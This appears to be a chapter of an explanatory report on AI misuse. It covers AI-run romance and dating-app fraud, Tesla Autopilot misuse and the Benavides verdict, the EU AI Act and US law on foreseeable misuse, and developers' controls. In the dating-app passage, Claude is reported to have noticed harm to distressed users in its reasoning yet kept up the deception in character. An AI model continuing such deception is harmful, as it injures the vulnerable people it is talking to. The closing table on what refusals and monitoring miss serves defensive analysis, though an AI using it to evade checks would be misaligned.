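An influence campaign almost certainly needs to convince more than ten voters to succeed, but a fraudster can do very well from ten people who hand over their savings. Fraudsters can also buy access to an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam that found its victims through social media adverts and used ChatGPT to make its messages more engaging and less obviously foreign.

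Labour used to be the main limit on fraud that depends on long conversations. Suppose a victim pays only after 90 messages, and a worker earning $5 an hour takes one minute to write each message. Each conversation costs $7.50, so if victims pay $50 on average, the scheme breaks even when about one in seven people pays. If a model writes each message for a tenth of a cent, the conversation costs 9 cents and only about one in 550 people has to pay. The scheme can still make money if the model is much less convincing than the worker, partly because it becomes profitable to approach people who would probably say no.

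In one case in Anthropic's report, a China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps that promised real people but filled about three-quarters of the profiles with AI characters. In two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people. The apps limited how many messages people could send and charged them for more. The studio hired real people for tasks the model couldn't do, such as live video calls.

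Distribution mattered here too, since the studio had to get its apps past the reviewers at Apple's and Google's stores. But people who install a dating app want to talk, so the studio avoided the indifference that makes most propaganda fail. The characters reached 25,000 people, though that count doesn't measure how many paid or how much they lost. It is still better evidence of harm than thousands of unread articles, because each of these people was talking to an invented character.

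No single exchange would have revealed the fraud. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing or companion app, which can be honest if its users know what they are talking to. Only the advertising set this app apart, and Claude never saw it. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic examined, though, Claude did identify the harm in its reasoning, sometimes after a user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but stayed in character. The studio is to blame for the deception, but a better-designed model might have stopped at that point.

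## Driver assistance and the dispute over who is at fault

The studio behind the fake dating profiles set out to deceive people, so there is little doubt that it was to blame. Fault is harder to assign when a driver looks away from the road because the car seems able to drive itself.

Many new cars can steer, accelerate and brake by themselves for long stretches. The engineering body SAE ranks such systems from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere). At Level 2, the car controls its speed and its position in the lane, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system. Its cruise control keeps a safe distance from the car in front, and its Autosteer feature keeps the car in its lane.

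### The conditions a system is built for

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, including the types of road, speeds, weather and light. Motorways are a fairly easy domain because they have no stop signs or crossroads, so a system designed only for motorways doesn't need to deal with them. On a country road, the same system might follow the lane perfectly for miles and then drive straight through a junction.

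The software in a driverless taxi has to keep the car within its domain, but in a Level 2 car the driver must do this unless the manufacturer builds in a block. Autopilot's manual said that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads (those that traffic joins and leaves by ramps), with a fully attentive driver. Yet Tesla also let drivers activate it on two-lane county roads, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The software could evidently detect the type of road, because it limited the car to 45 miles per hour off the highway.

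A driver can also misuse Autopilot on the right kind of road by not watching. Suppose a system needs its driver to step in once every 5,000 miles on average. The driver would not have to step in on about 98% of 100-mile trips, and would have a two-in-three chance of never having to in 20 such trips. A driver who never had to step in would learn that watching the road is wasted effort. At 60 miles per hour, a driver may have only a few seconds to react, whereas a lawyer who puts off checking a citation can still do it before filing.

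Tesla relied mainly on warnings to prevent misuse of Autopilot. Whenever a driver turned on Autosteer, the car displayed a message to keep hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. If the driver seemed inattentive, the car sounded an alarm. Repeated alarms led to a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until the driver pulled over, put the car in park and set off again. Holding the wheel is weak evidence of attention, since a driver can do it while looking at the floor.

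### What the US regulator found

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after 11 incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* (2024) explains that it set aside 489 of them, for example because another driver was at fault or there was too little data.

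In 211 of the remaining 467 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. In 111, the driver had switched Autosteer off by steering, apparently without realising, and the car left the road. In the other 145, the car left a slippery road. Tesla advised against using the system on such roads.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard had been visible in the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could determine this. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases and for less than two seconds in only eight. Among the 135 drivers whose response was on record, 82% braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet these drivers had passed the car's attention checks, which suggests that the checks measured something other than attention.

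NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier". If a driver adjusted the steering in a rival's car, the lane-keeping paused and then resumed by itself. Autopilot resisted the adjustment and then switched Autosteer off, which could discourage drivers from steering. Rivals also tended to use words like "assist" in their product names, whereas "Autopilot" suggests that the driver isn't in control.

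The agency concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it more than was justified, given its weak checks on their attention, and that this led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". Such misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. The EU's AI Act uses a similar phrase, "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

None of this shows that driving with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it. People in ordinary cars also hit things they had five seconds to see, and NHTSA had no reliable crash rate to compare, because Tesla mostly receives data on crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices. Airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. The comparison with rivals is better evidence of a design problem, because other companies had made safer choices for the same kind of product, but it doesn't show how many crashes those choices prevented.

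### The recall and its uncertain results

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all of its vehicles on US roads. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* to NHTSA, Tesla accepted that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but did not agree with the agency's analysis. The remedy, a free software update, made the alerts more prominent, added checks for drivers who used Autosteer off controlled-access highways, and suspended the feature for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

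Almost 99% of the cars had the update by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). It is less clear whether the update works. Twenty later crashes and NHTSA's own preliminary tests of updated cars prompted the agency to open a second investigation on the day it closed the first. NHTSA's *RQ24009 Open Resume* (2024) notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The agency does not appear to have published a conclusion.

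Some drivers evidently still get past the safeguards. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes a congressman's letter about 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas. He asked whether NHTSA had tested what happens when a driver covers the cabin camera or wears sunglasses or a hat. The videos can't show how common this is, and some may be staged.

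The letter also covers Full Self-Driving, a more advanced Tesla system that can change lanes and obey traffic signals but still requires an attentive driver. NHTSA is investigating the system's performance in poor visibility and its traffic violations. Those investigations mostly concern the car's errors rather than drivers' behavior, which was the main concern in the Autopilot case.

### Benavides v. Tesla

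On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida. He pressed the accelerator to go faster than the software's limit of 45 miles per hour. The dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he did this, but Autopilot kept steering. At 62 miles per hour he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

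The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car detected the stop sign, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but did not warn McGee about them or brake. Autopilot shut itself off and showed a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before the impact. The Tesla hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

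Angulo and the estate of Benavides sued Tesla, arguing among other things that the design was defective and the warnings inadequate. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

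Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the case was still pending in July. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages. It also reports that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for its handling of the crash data. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that it did not have the data, but an outside researcher recovered it.

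Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensation, but the two sides disagree about which figure to multiply. Using the full $129 million gives a limit of $387 million, well above the punitive award. Using only Tesla's share gives a limit of about $128 million, which would cut Tesla's total to around $170 million.

### The case against the driver

If misuse is mainly a human problem, McGee should be a good example of it. He testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that it was his job to react to stop signs. He told the police that he had dropped his phone, looked down and run the stop sign. If he had looked up, he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at his speed.

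McGee had also been warned many times. In three months he received 23 strikeouts for inattentive driving, and when he crashed he was one chime away from his second strikeout of the day. He was speeding towards a junction while feeling around for a phone, which is dangerous in any car. Other drivers run the same stop sign without Autopilot, and the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted even without it.

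The US Chamber of Commerce and three other trade groups support Tesla's appeal. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), they argue that a reasonably safe product doesn't become unsafe because the most reckless customers can misuse it. They add that manufacturers have no duty to warn people of obvious dangers, and that too many such warnings teach people to ignore all warnings.

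This is a strong case against McGee, but parts of it also count against Tesla. The company recorded his strikeouts but, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida noted, did not give him more training or significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. McGee also testified he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. A driver can know he is responsible and still believe the car will catch this particular mistake.

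### The nearest person and the product

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) explains in *Moral Crumple Zones* why people like McGee tend to get the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human can absorb the blame and so protect the technology, even if that person had little control over what happened. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control.

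McGee fits this description only partly. He could have braked or steered at any time, he chose to speed, and the jury did not assign him all the blame. Elish's argument applies better to someone who has supervised an uneventful drive for an hour and suddenly has to take over. McGee's car travelled only about 150 feet between Autopilot's shutdown and the impact, too short a distance for almost anyone to look up, understand the danger and stop. A rule that makes the driver responsible throughout may settle who pays, but it doesn't make people better at staying attentive for long periods.

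In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection, that debates about the harms of AI too often assume the products work. Calling something misuse can make the same assumption, since it implies that the product would have been fine if used correctly. The paper's list of the ways products fail includes missing safety features and overstated capabilities.

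On this view, a Level 2 system includes whatever is supposed to keep the driver attentive. If drivers can pass the attention checks without watching the road, part of the product doesn't work, however well the car steers. This seems right, and NHTSA's findings support it. The argument is weaker on emergency braking, which could operate at up to 90 miles per hour. The two sides disputed whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled it, and one of the plaintiffs' experts never firmly concluded that it should have activated.

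The evidence on overstated capabilities is also mixed, because it is easier to show that Tesla's marketing was misleading than that it misled McGee. Before he bought his car, Tesla claimed in a video that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Parts of the video were staged, and a car crashed during filming. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in a 2017 talk that in about two years owners would be able to sleep while their cars drove. There is no evidence that McGee saw the video or heard the talk, although he had probably watched other videos online, including one of people driving without their hands.

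Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) argue in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents focuses attention on the last step before the harm and neglects the incentives and structures that made that harm likely. Tesla could expect to sell more cars if Autopilot did more of the driving and interrupted drivers less, while part of the risk fell on bystanders. A competitor that added more alarms and chose a modest name might have lost customers to Tesla. These pressures can lead to what Parasuraman and Riley called abuse, even if nobody wants a crash.

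McGee is still at fault under the incentives argument, but changing carmakers' incentives may also help prevent crashes. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on US mines, where injuries became less common once operators had to include their safety records in reports to investors. Large damages might have a similar effect on carmakers. The $200 million award is nearly twice the $105 million maximum civil penalty that the US government can impose for a related series of vehicle safety violations.

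### What tighter limits would cost

Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the case as raising an old question in product liability law: how far companies must go to make their products foolproof. The plaintiffs argued that the Model S should have had geofencing to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane.

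The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies reply that none of these was standard in 2019 and that each would have involved trade-offs. A car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it. They also fear that companies will leave out helpful features if offering one makes them liable for not offering others.

No design can prevent every misuse. Even the plaintiffs' experts accepted that confining Autopilot to suitable roads would not have stopped McGee from accelerating. Blocking a useful feature can also do harm. Suppose that on country roads Autosteer prevents 30 crashes a year among drivers who would have drifted out of their lane, and causes 20 among drivers who stop watching. Blocking it there would mean ten more crashes a year. In reality, blocking it could increase or reduce crashes, and the gaps in Tesla's crash data make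 the effect hard to estimate.

Some limits are much less burdensome than others, though. Tesla's software already treated country roads differently when it set the speed limit, so blocking Autosteer there would probably have required little new technology. General Motors had offered a system that combined geofencing with a driver-facing camera since 2017, though only on one Cadillac model. A longer lockout would hardly have affected attentive drivers, because it applies only to people who keep ignoring the alarms. McGee was locked out about once every four days on average, and each time he could use Autopilot again as soon as he had stopped and restarted the car.

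Tesla later introduced suspensions in a recall, through software alone. This is good evidence that suspensions were technically feasible by 2023, but Florida law judges a product by the knowledge and technology available when the company made it. The recall therefore doesn't prove that the 2019 design was defective.

### Telling user fault from design fault

Four facts help to separate a user's fault from a designer's, and they can point in different directions in the same case.

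| Fact | Suggests user fault | Suggests design fault |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Few people would make this mistake | Many ordinary users make it |
| Warnings | The user got a clear warning in time to act | The warning was vague, late or easy to dismiss |
| Marketing | The company was frank about the limits | The company promised or implied more than the product could do |
| Cost of a technical block | A block would remove a useful function from many people | A cheap block would affect few careful users |

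The strongest point against Tesla is that the misuse was predictable. One driver who ignores the road may simply be reckless, but when investigators find the same pattern in more than 200 crashes, replacing one driver with another is unlikely to solve the problem. The warnings are harder to judge, because they were clear and McGee understood them, but the penalty for ignoring them was only a brief stop at the roadside. On cost, the plaintiffs have the strongest case for a longer lockout and the weakest for braking at hazards outside the lane.

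Similar facts can suggest that the driver was at fault, as in a fatal crash in Texas. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a Model 3 crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious crashes, found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. McGee never pressed his accelerator by more than 20%, and his car kept steering while he looked for his phone. Better attention checks might have kept McGee's eyes on the road, but they would probably have made no difference in the Texas crash.

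## How the law assigns responsibility for misuse

The Florida jury divided the blame for George McGee's crash more than six years after it happened. The EU's AI Act is meant to settle responsibility earlier, by setting duties for providers and deployers before anyone gets hurt. US law also sets duties in advance for medical devices, but otherwise leaves most misuse of AI for courts and agencies to deal with afterwards.

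Duties under the AI Act depend mainly on a system's purpose. The Act bans AI for a few purposes and sets its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. High-risk systems include AI in products that need an outside safety assessment, such as most diagnostic software, and AI intended for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and much police work. Most other systems are subject to light duties or none.

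### What providers and deployers must do

Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider must reduce those risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for any that remain, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The maker of the X-ray software would therefore have to consider that a tired doctor might treat a low place in the queue as an all-clear. If marking each film "not yet read" would prevent the error, a warning in the manual would not be enough, though Article 13 would still require the manual to cover the risk.

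Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. This is a modest demand, given how often wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment. The article does not set a share of errors that overseers must catch.

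Article 26 requires deployers to use the system according to its instructions, monitor it, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that left the X-ray queue to a junior doctor at night would probably breach these duties even if the provider had done everything right. Providers and deployers must also support their staff's AI literacy.

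For systems that identify people by their faces, the Act generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can waive this for police. The requirement may add little, because both people would be judging the same resemblance. The Act also bars police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on such a match. Robert Dillon's arrest might have satisfied this second rule, because the officer also had a line-up.

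### A recruiter and an office assistant

These duties are fairly clear for a product sold for one job, but much less clear for a general-purpose tool. Suppose a firm receives 400 applications for a vacancy. Its staff already use a general-purpose AI assistant to write emails and summarise documents, so a recruiter uploads the CVs and asks it to pick the best 20. The provider's terms of use forbid screening job applicants.

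Hiring is on the high-risk list, so someone should have high-risk duties here. Under Article 25, a firm that changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. But this can happen only if the system was not high-risk already, which depends on how the original provider presented it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) suggest three outcomes:

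| How the provider presents the assistant | Is it high-risk from the start? | The firm's likely role |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable for any office task, with nothing excluded | Probably yes | Deployer |
| Screening forbidden in the terms, but promoted in adverts | Probably yes | Deployer |
| Screening clearly forbidden in all materials | No | Provider, if the firm has changed the purpose |

In the last case, the firm takes on all of a provider's duties. It has to run a risk-management process, show that the system's training data was suitable, write technical documentation and register the system in an EU database. A firm that bought an office assistant can do almost none of this without help from the company that built it.

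The July 2026 amendment, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The recruiter's firm would then have a provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to fulfil them. In practice, it would have to stop using the assistant to screen CVs.

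The maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the lower of the two applies, so a firm with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000.

The firm can't easily avoid the high-risk rules by arguing that a person made the final choice. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines treat human involvement as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as a reason to exempt them. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but never those that profile people, and ranking applicants by their CVs is almost certainly profiling. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that this exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

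### Where the lawyers disagree

Lawyers disagree about what a provider intends if it neither promotes nor forbids a use. In *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, an early 2025 article in CEE Legal Matters, Dessislava Savova of Clifford Chance says that providers of general-purpose systems could distinguish between intending a high-risk use and merely not preventing it. Most of the responsibility would then move to the customer. The article adds that regulators might disagree, for example if a provider's usage policy expressly allowed such a use.

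The Commission's later draft guidelines are closer to the regulators' position. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as intended, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. It is also unclear what happens if a provider forbids CV screening in general but allows it for a few large clients. One could argue that the provider is in effect offering two systems with different purposes, so that a deal ordinary customers know nothing about doesn't impose duties on them.

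It is also unclear whether one employee's actions can make a firm a provider. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry calls the rules a potential "massive time bomb", because a company might become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. The company might find out only when a rejected applicant uses data protection law to ask how it made the decision. Victoria Hordern of Taylor Wessing says companies know their staff may use AI in ways they haven't permitted, and are trying to anticipate this through policies and training.

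There is good reason to count the employee's act against the firm. The firm got its shortlist from the assistant, and if a written policy were enough to excuse the firm, companies could forbid the practice on paper and quietly benefit from it.

The Act's wording gives some support to the opposite view. Article 25 applies to someone who modifies a system's intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its documents and marketing. A recruiter who uploads some CVs doesn't change those materials. If every use outside the purpose also changed the purpose, the Act's separate concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse would cover very little. A court might well distinguish between a recruiter who does this once and a hiring department that does it every week.

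Under the second view, however, if the recruiter has not changed the purpose and the provider has properly excluded screening, the assistant never becomes high-risk, so nobody has high-risk duties towards the 400 applicants. They would have to rely on data protection and discrimination law. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle some of these questions.

### Purposes that the EU bans

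Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans using AI for certain purposes, however well the system works. The banned purposes include scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of them, and building face databases by indiscriminately collecting photos from the internet. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person. These bans have applied since February 2025.

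The ban on harmful manipulation applies only to systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the provider did not intend these effects.

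The studio that filled its dating apps with invented characters clearly deceived its users, and many of them presumably would not have paid to write to a machine. It is less certain that their losses amount to significant harm. A political chatbot that uses false statistics to shift people's opinions by a few points would be even harder to ban on this basis, because it is difficult to show that such a small change harmed anyone.

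A newer ban, in force since 2 December 2026, covers "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photos into sexual images. It applies to realistic images, video or audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person engaged in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that national authorities will be the main enforcers and that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of annual turnover.

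A provider can break this ban by selling a system for making such images, or by selling a general image generator that foreseeably and repeatably produces them and lacks adequate safeguards. Safeguards might include filters, refusal training, and abuse detection. They need not be perfect, but the provider has to account for foreseeable attempts to get around them and correct reported misuse. Forbidding sexual images in the terms of use would clearly not be enough.

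A deployer breaks the AI Act's ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such images, so making one by accident doesn't count. People acting for personal reasons are not deployers, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home seems to be outside the ban. The ban still covers the app's provider, and criminal law may apply to the teenager.

*Targeted and Ignored*, an audit by Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), gives some idea of the problem before the ban. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that 50, 46 of them women, were depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. Only eight were shown outright in manipulated images. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudification app beside the politician's biography or portrait.

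Shultz and colleagues argue that EU rules applied only after the harm was done and placed the strongest duties on the largest platforms, while most of the material is on small sites, often outside the EU. The ban addresses the first complaint, but it will be hard to enforce against sites outside the EU. The Commission has started with companies it can reach. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta whether such apps are available or spreading on their services, and what they have done about it. The Commission is also consulting on guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027.

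### Delays and exemptions

The bans apply now, but the high-risk duties do not. The amendment postponed the duties for the listed uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as the X-ray software, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The recruiter's firm would therefore not yet have these duties even if it became the provider of a high-risk system.

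One reason for the delay is that the technical standards meant to tell companies how to comply are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, says that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. It is reasonable not to fine companies for failing to follow standards that do not exist yet, but people affected by these systems have to wait longer for protection.

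High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private firm could apparently keep using a hiring tool from 2027 for years without the firm or the tool's maker taking on the new duties. Driver assistance is also mostly outside these duties, because the EU regulates cars under separate safety laws.

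The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates it. It would therefore not apply if a European army used a general-purpose model in the ways that Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon. Because the exemption is limited to exclusive use for these purposes, the Act would apply if police later used the army's surveillance system to watch football crowds. It would still not apply if a system spread from one intelligence task to another.

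### Off-label use in American medicine

US medical device law comes closest to the EU's approach. A company generally can't sell an AI device that poses more than a low risk until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared or approved it for a stated intended use. The invented X-ray software almost exactly matches the agency's category for software that helps prioritise medical images. Such software may flag urgent-looking scans for doctors, but it must not remove any from the reading queue, and a doctor still has to read each one.

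Doctors may nevertheless use a legally sold device for a purpose outside its clearance, which is called off-label use. Federal law stops the FDA from interfering with this choice when a doctor is treating a patient. So if the junior doctor worked in Ohio, reading the low ranking as an all-clear would not in itself break the FDA's rules. If the patient sued, the court would ask whether a reasonably careful doctor would have done the same.

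Off-label use has benefits. Companies often test devices on adults with common conditions, so a doctor who treats children or people with rare diseases may have nothing better. The doctor can also assess the individual patient, which a regulator can't. But this freedom depends on the doctor's ability to judge whether the device will work in the new situation. That is harder with AI, because the doctor can't easily tell from a score whether it means the same thing for a different question or kind of patient.

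Manufacturers generally may not promote off-label uses. Under a 2021 FDA rule, however, a company's knowledge that doctors use its device in an unapproved way does not by itself show that the company intends that use. The Commission's draft guidelines are stricter about general-purpose systems, since a provider that does not rule out foreseeable high-risk uses may be treated as intending them.

### American rules outside medicine

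The United States has no general federal law on using AI outside its purpose. People harmed by such use mostly sue under older laws. In the Tesla case, a jury divided the blame under product liability law, and in *Osorio v. Kilmer*, the claim rests on the Constitution.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices by both deployers and providers of AI systems. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, a deployer, from using face recognition for five years. It alleged that the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent false matches, and that staff had followed or accused innocent customers as a result. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, a provider that had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when testing showed 53%.

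The Federal Trade Commission has been less willing to hold providers responsible for what their customers might do. In 2024 it took action against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce detailed fake reviews, but it set aside the resulting order in December 2025, reasoning that a tool's potential for misuse was not enough to make offering it illegal. The EU takes nearly the opposite approach to image generators, holding the provider responsible for foreseeable misuse if its safeguards are inadequate.

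Federal agencies must follow stricter rules when they use AI. A White House memo from April 2025 requires them to test "high-impact" systems before use, assess their effects and train the people who operate them. It exempts national security systems, as the AI Act does.

State laws differ mainly in whether liability depends on intent or effect. A Texas law in force since January 2026 forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to incite self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. A company that ignored a foreseeable misuse would probably not break it. In Illinois, employers have been liable since the same month if their use of AI in hiring has a discriminatory effect, whatever they intended. They must also tell applicants that they are using it. New York City requires an independent bias audit before an employer uses certain automated hiring tools, even if no one has been harmed.

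The recruiter's firm would find it harder to escape the Illinois law than the AI Act. Its liability would depend on whether using the office assistant led to discrimination against applicants, regardless of what the assistant was for or whether one employee had changed its purpose. The software company can be sued too. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed a rejected applicant to sue Workday on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers who used its screening software. Workday sells its software for hiring, though, so the theory would be harder to apply to a company that forbids using its office assistant that way.

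Applicants first have to discover that an AI system rejected them, and then gather evidence of a pattern that only the employer or the software company can see. Few people will do this over one job. State rules may also change, because a December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

Shultz and colleagues note that new US and UK rules require platforms to remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours, while the EU sets no fixed deadline. The EU tries harder to keep the apps that make these images off the market, but a victim whose image is already online may get more help from the American rule.

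### The incentive to write a narrow purpose

The AI Act's main weakness is that a provider's duties depend on the system's purpose, which the provider itself defines. If a company excludes hiring from its office assistant's purpose, it can keep the assistant out of the high-risk category. Any customer who uses the assistant to screen CVs can then be left with the provider's duties, and the company can avoid having to help that customer comply. CEE Legal Matters reports that some providers had begun to write such restrictions into their terms by early 2025.

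Article 9's duty to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse does not solve this problem, because it applies only to systems that are already high-risk. If the provider of an office assistant properly excludes hiring, it does not have to manage the risk that recruiters will use the assistant for hiring anyway, however easy that is to foresee. Foreseeing this misuse gives the provider more reason to write the exclusion.

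Under the draft guidelines, a system's purpose depends on the provider's marketing as well as its terms of service. Excluding a use in the terms is not enough if the company's examples or product positioning promote that use, and any limits must be clear and consistent across all its materials. For example, a company whose adverts showed a recruiter with a ranked shortlist could not rely on its terms to avoid the high-risk rules.

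The draft guidelines deal well with a provider that forbids a use while promoting it, but not with one that forbids the use and never mentions it in its marketing. Recruiters will work out without an advert that a well-known AI office assistant can read CVs. Its provider can consistently forbid using it for hiring and still collect subscriptions from firms that do so every day. Nothing in the guidelines clearly makes such a provider responsible, even if it could see from its own records what was happening.

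A provider can have a legitimate reason to state a narrow purpose, beyond avoiding legal duties. If it has tested its assistant only on emails and summaries, it ought to tell customers not to use it for hiring. If the law treated every foreseeable use as intended, almost every general-purpose system would be high-risk, and providers would have to prepare the same documents for a tool that mostly writes emails as for one that decides who gets a job. Companies might also stop publishing limits if doing so no longer reduced their duties.

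The nudification ban offers a way around this for at least some uses. It depends on what a system can foreseeably do and whether its safeguards are adequate, so a provider cannot avoid it by writing a narrower purpose. That works well for sexual deepfakes made without consent, because they have no legitimate version that the safeguards would block. The same approach would be harder to apply to CVs, because a filter that stopped the assistant from ranking applicants might also stop it from helping a jobseeker improve an application.

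## Controls used by developers and organisations

The law can require safeguards against misuse, but developers and the organisations that use their systems have to make those safeguards work. A developer can change the model and observe how thousands of customers use it, but it seldom knows what happens after the model answers. An organisation such as a hospital or an employer usually can't change the model, but it can see what its staff do with the answers.

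### What a developer can detect

Developers of general-purpose models mostly rely on five controls, and each misses something.

| Control | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Nothing by itself, though it gives the developer grounds to act | Anyone who ignores it |
| Refusal by the model | Requests that are plainly harmful | Ordinary-looking requests with a harmful later use |
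| Verified access | People who can't show who they are or why they need a sensitive function | Verified people who abuse it, and stolen accounts |
| Monitoring | Patterns across many conversations | Use that looks normal, or that the developer can't see |
| Account ban | Nothing new, but it cuts off an account already caught | The same person with a new account or another company's model |

Refusals work best when the request reveals the harm. They did little against the dating-app studio, whose instructions looked legitimate. Verified access helps when the same answer is useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, a security engineer and a thief may both want code that tests for weak passwords. A developer can reserve such help for people who prove that they work in security, but this also shuts out students and small firms that lack the paperwork.

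Monitoring can reveal misuse that isn't visible in a single request, such as one account writing the same romantic message to 300 people. But misuse is rare, so most alerts will be false. If one account in 10,000 belongs to a fraudster, a monitor that flags 95% of fraudulent accounts and 1% of all others will flag more than 100 innocent accounts for each fraudulent one. A person or another system has to check flagged accounts more closely before the developer bans any of them.

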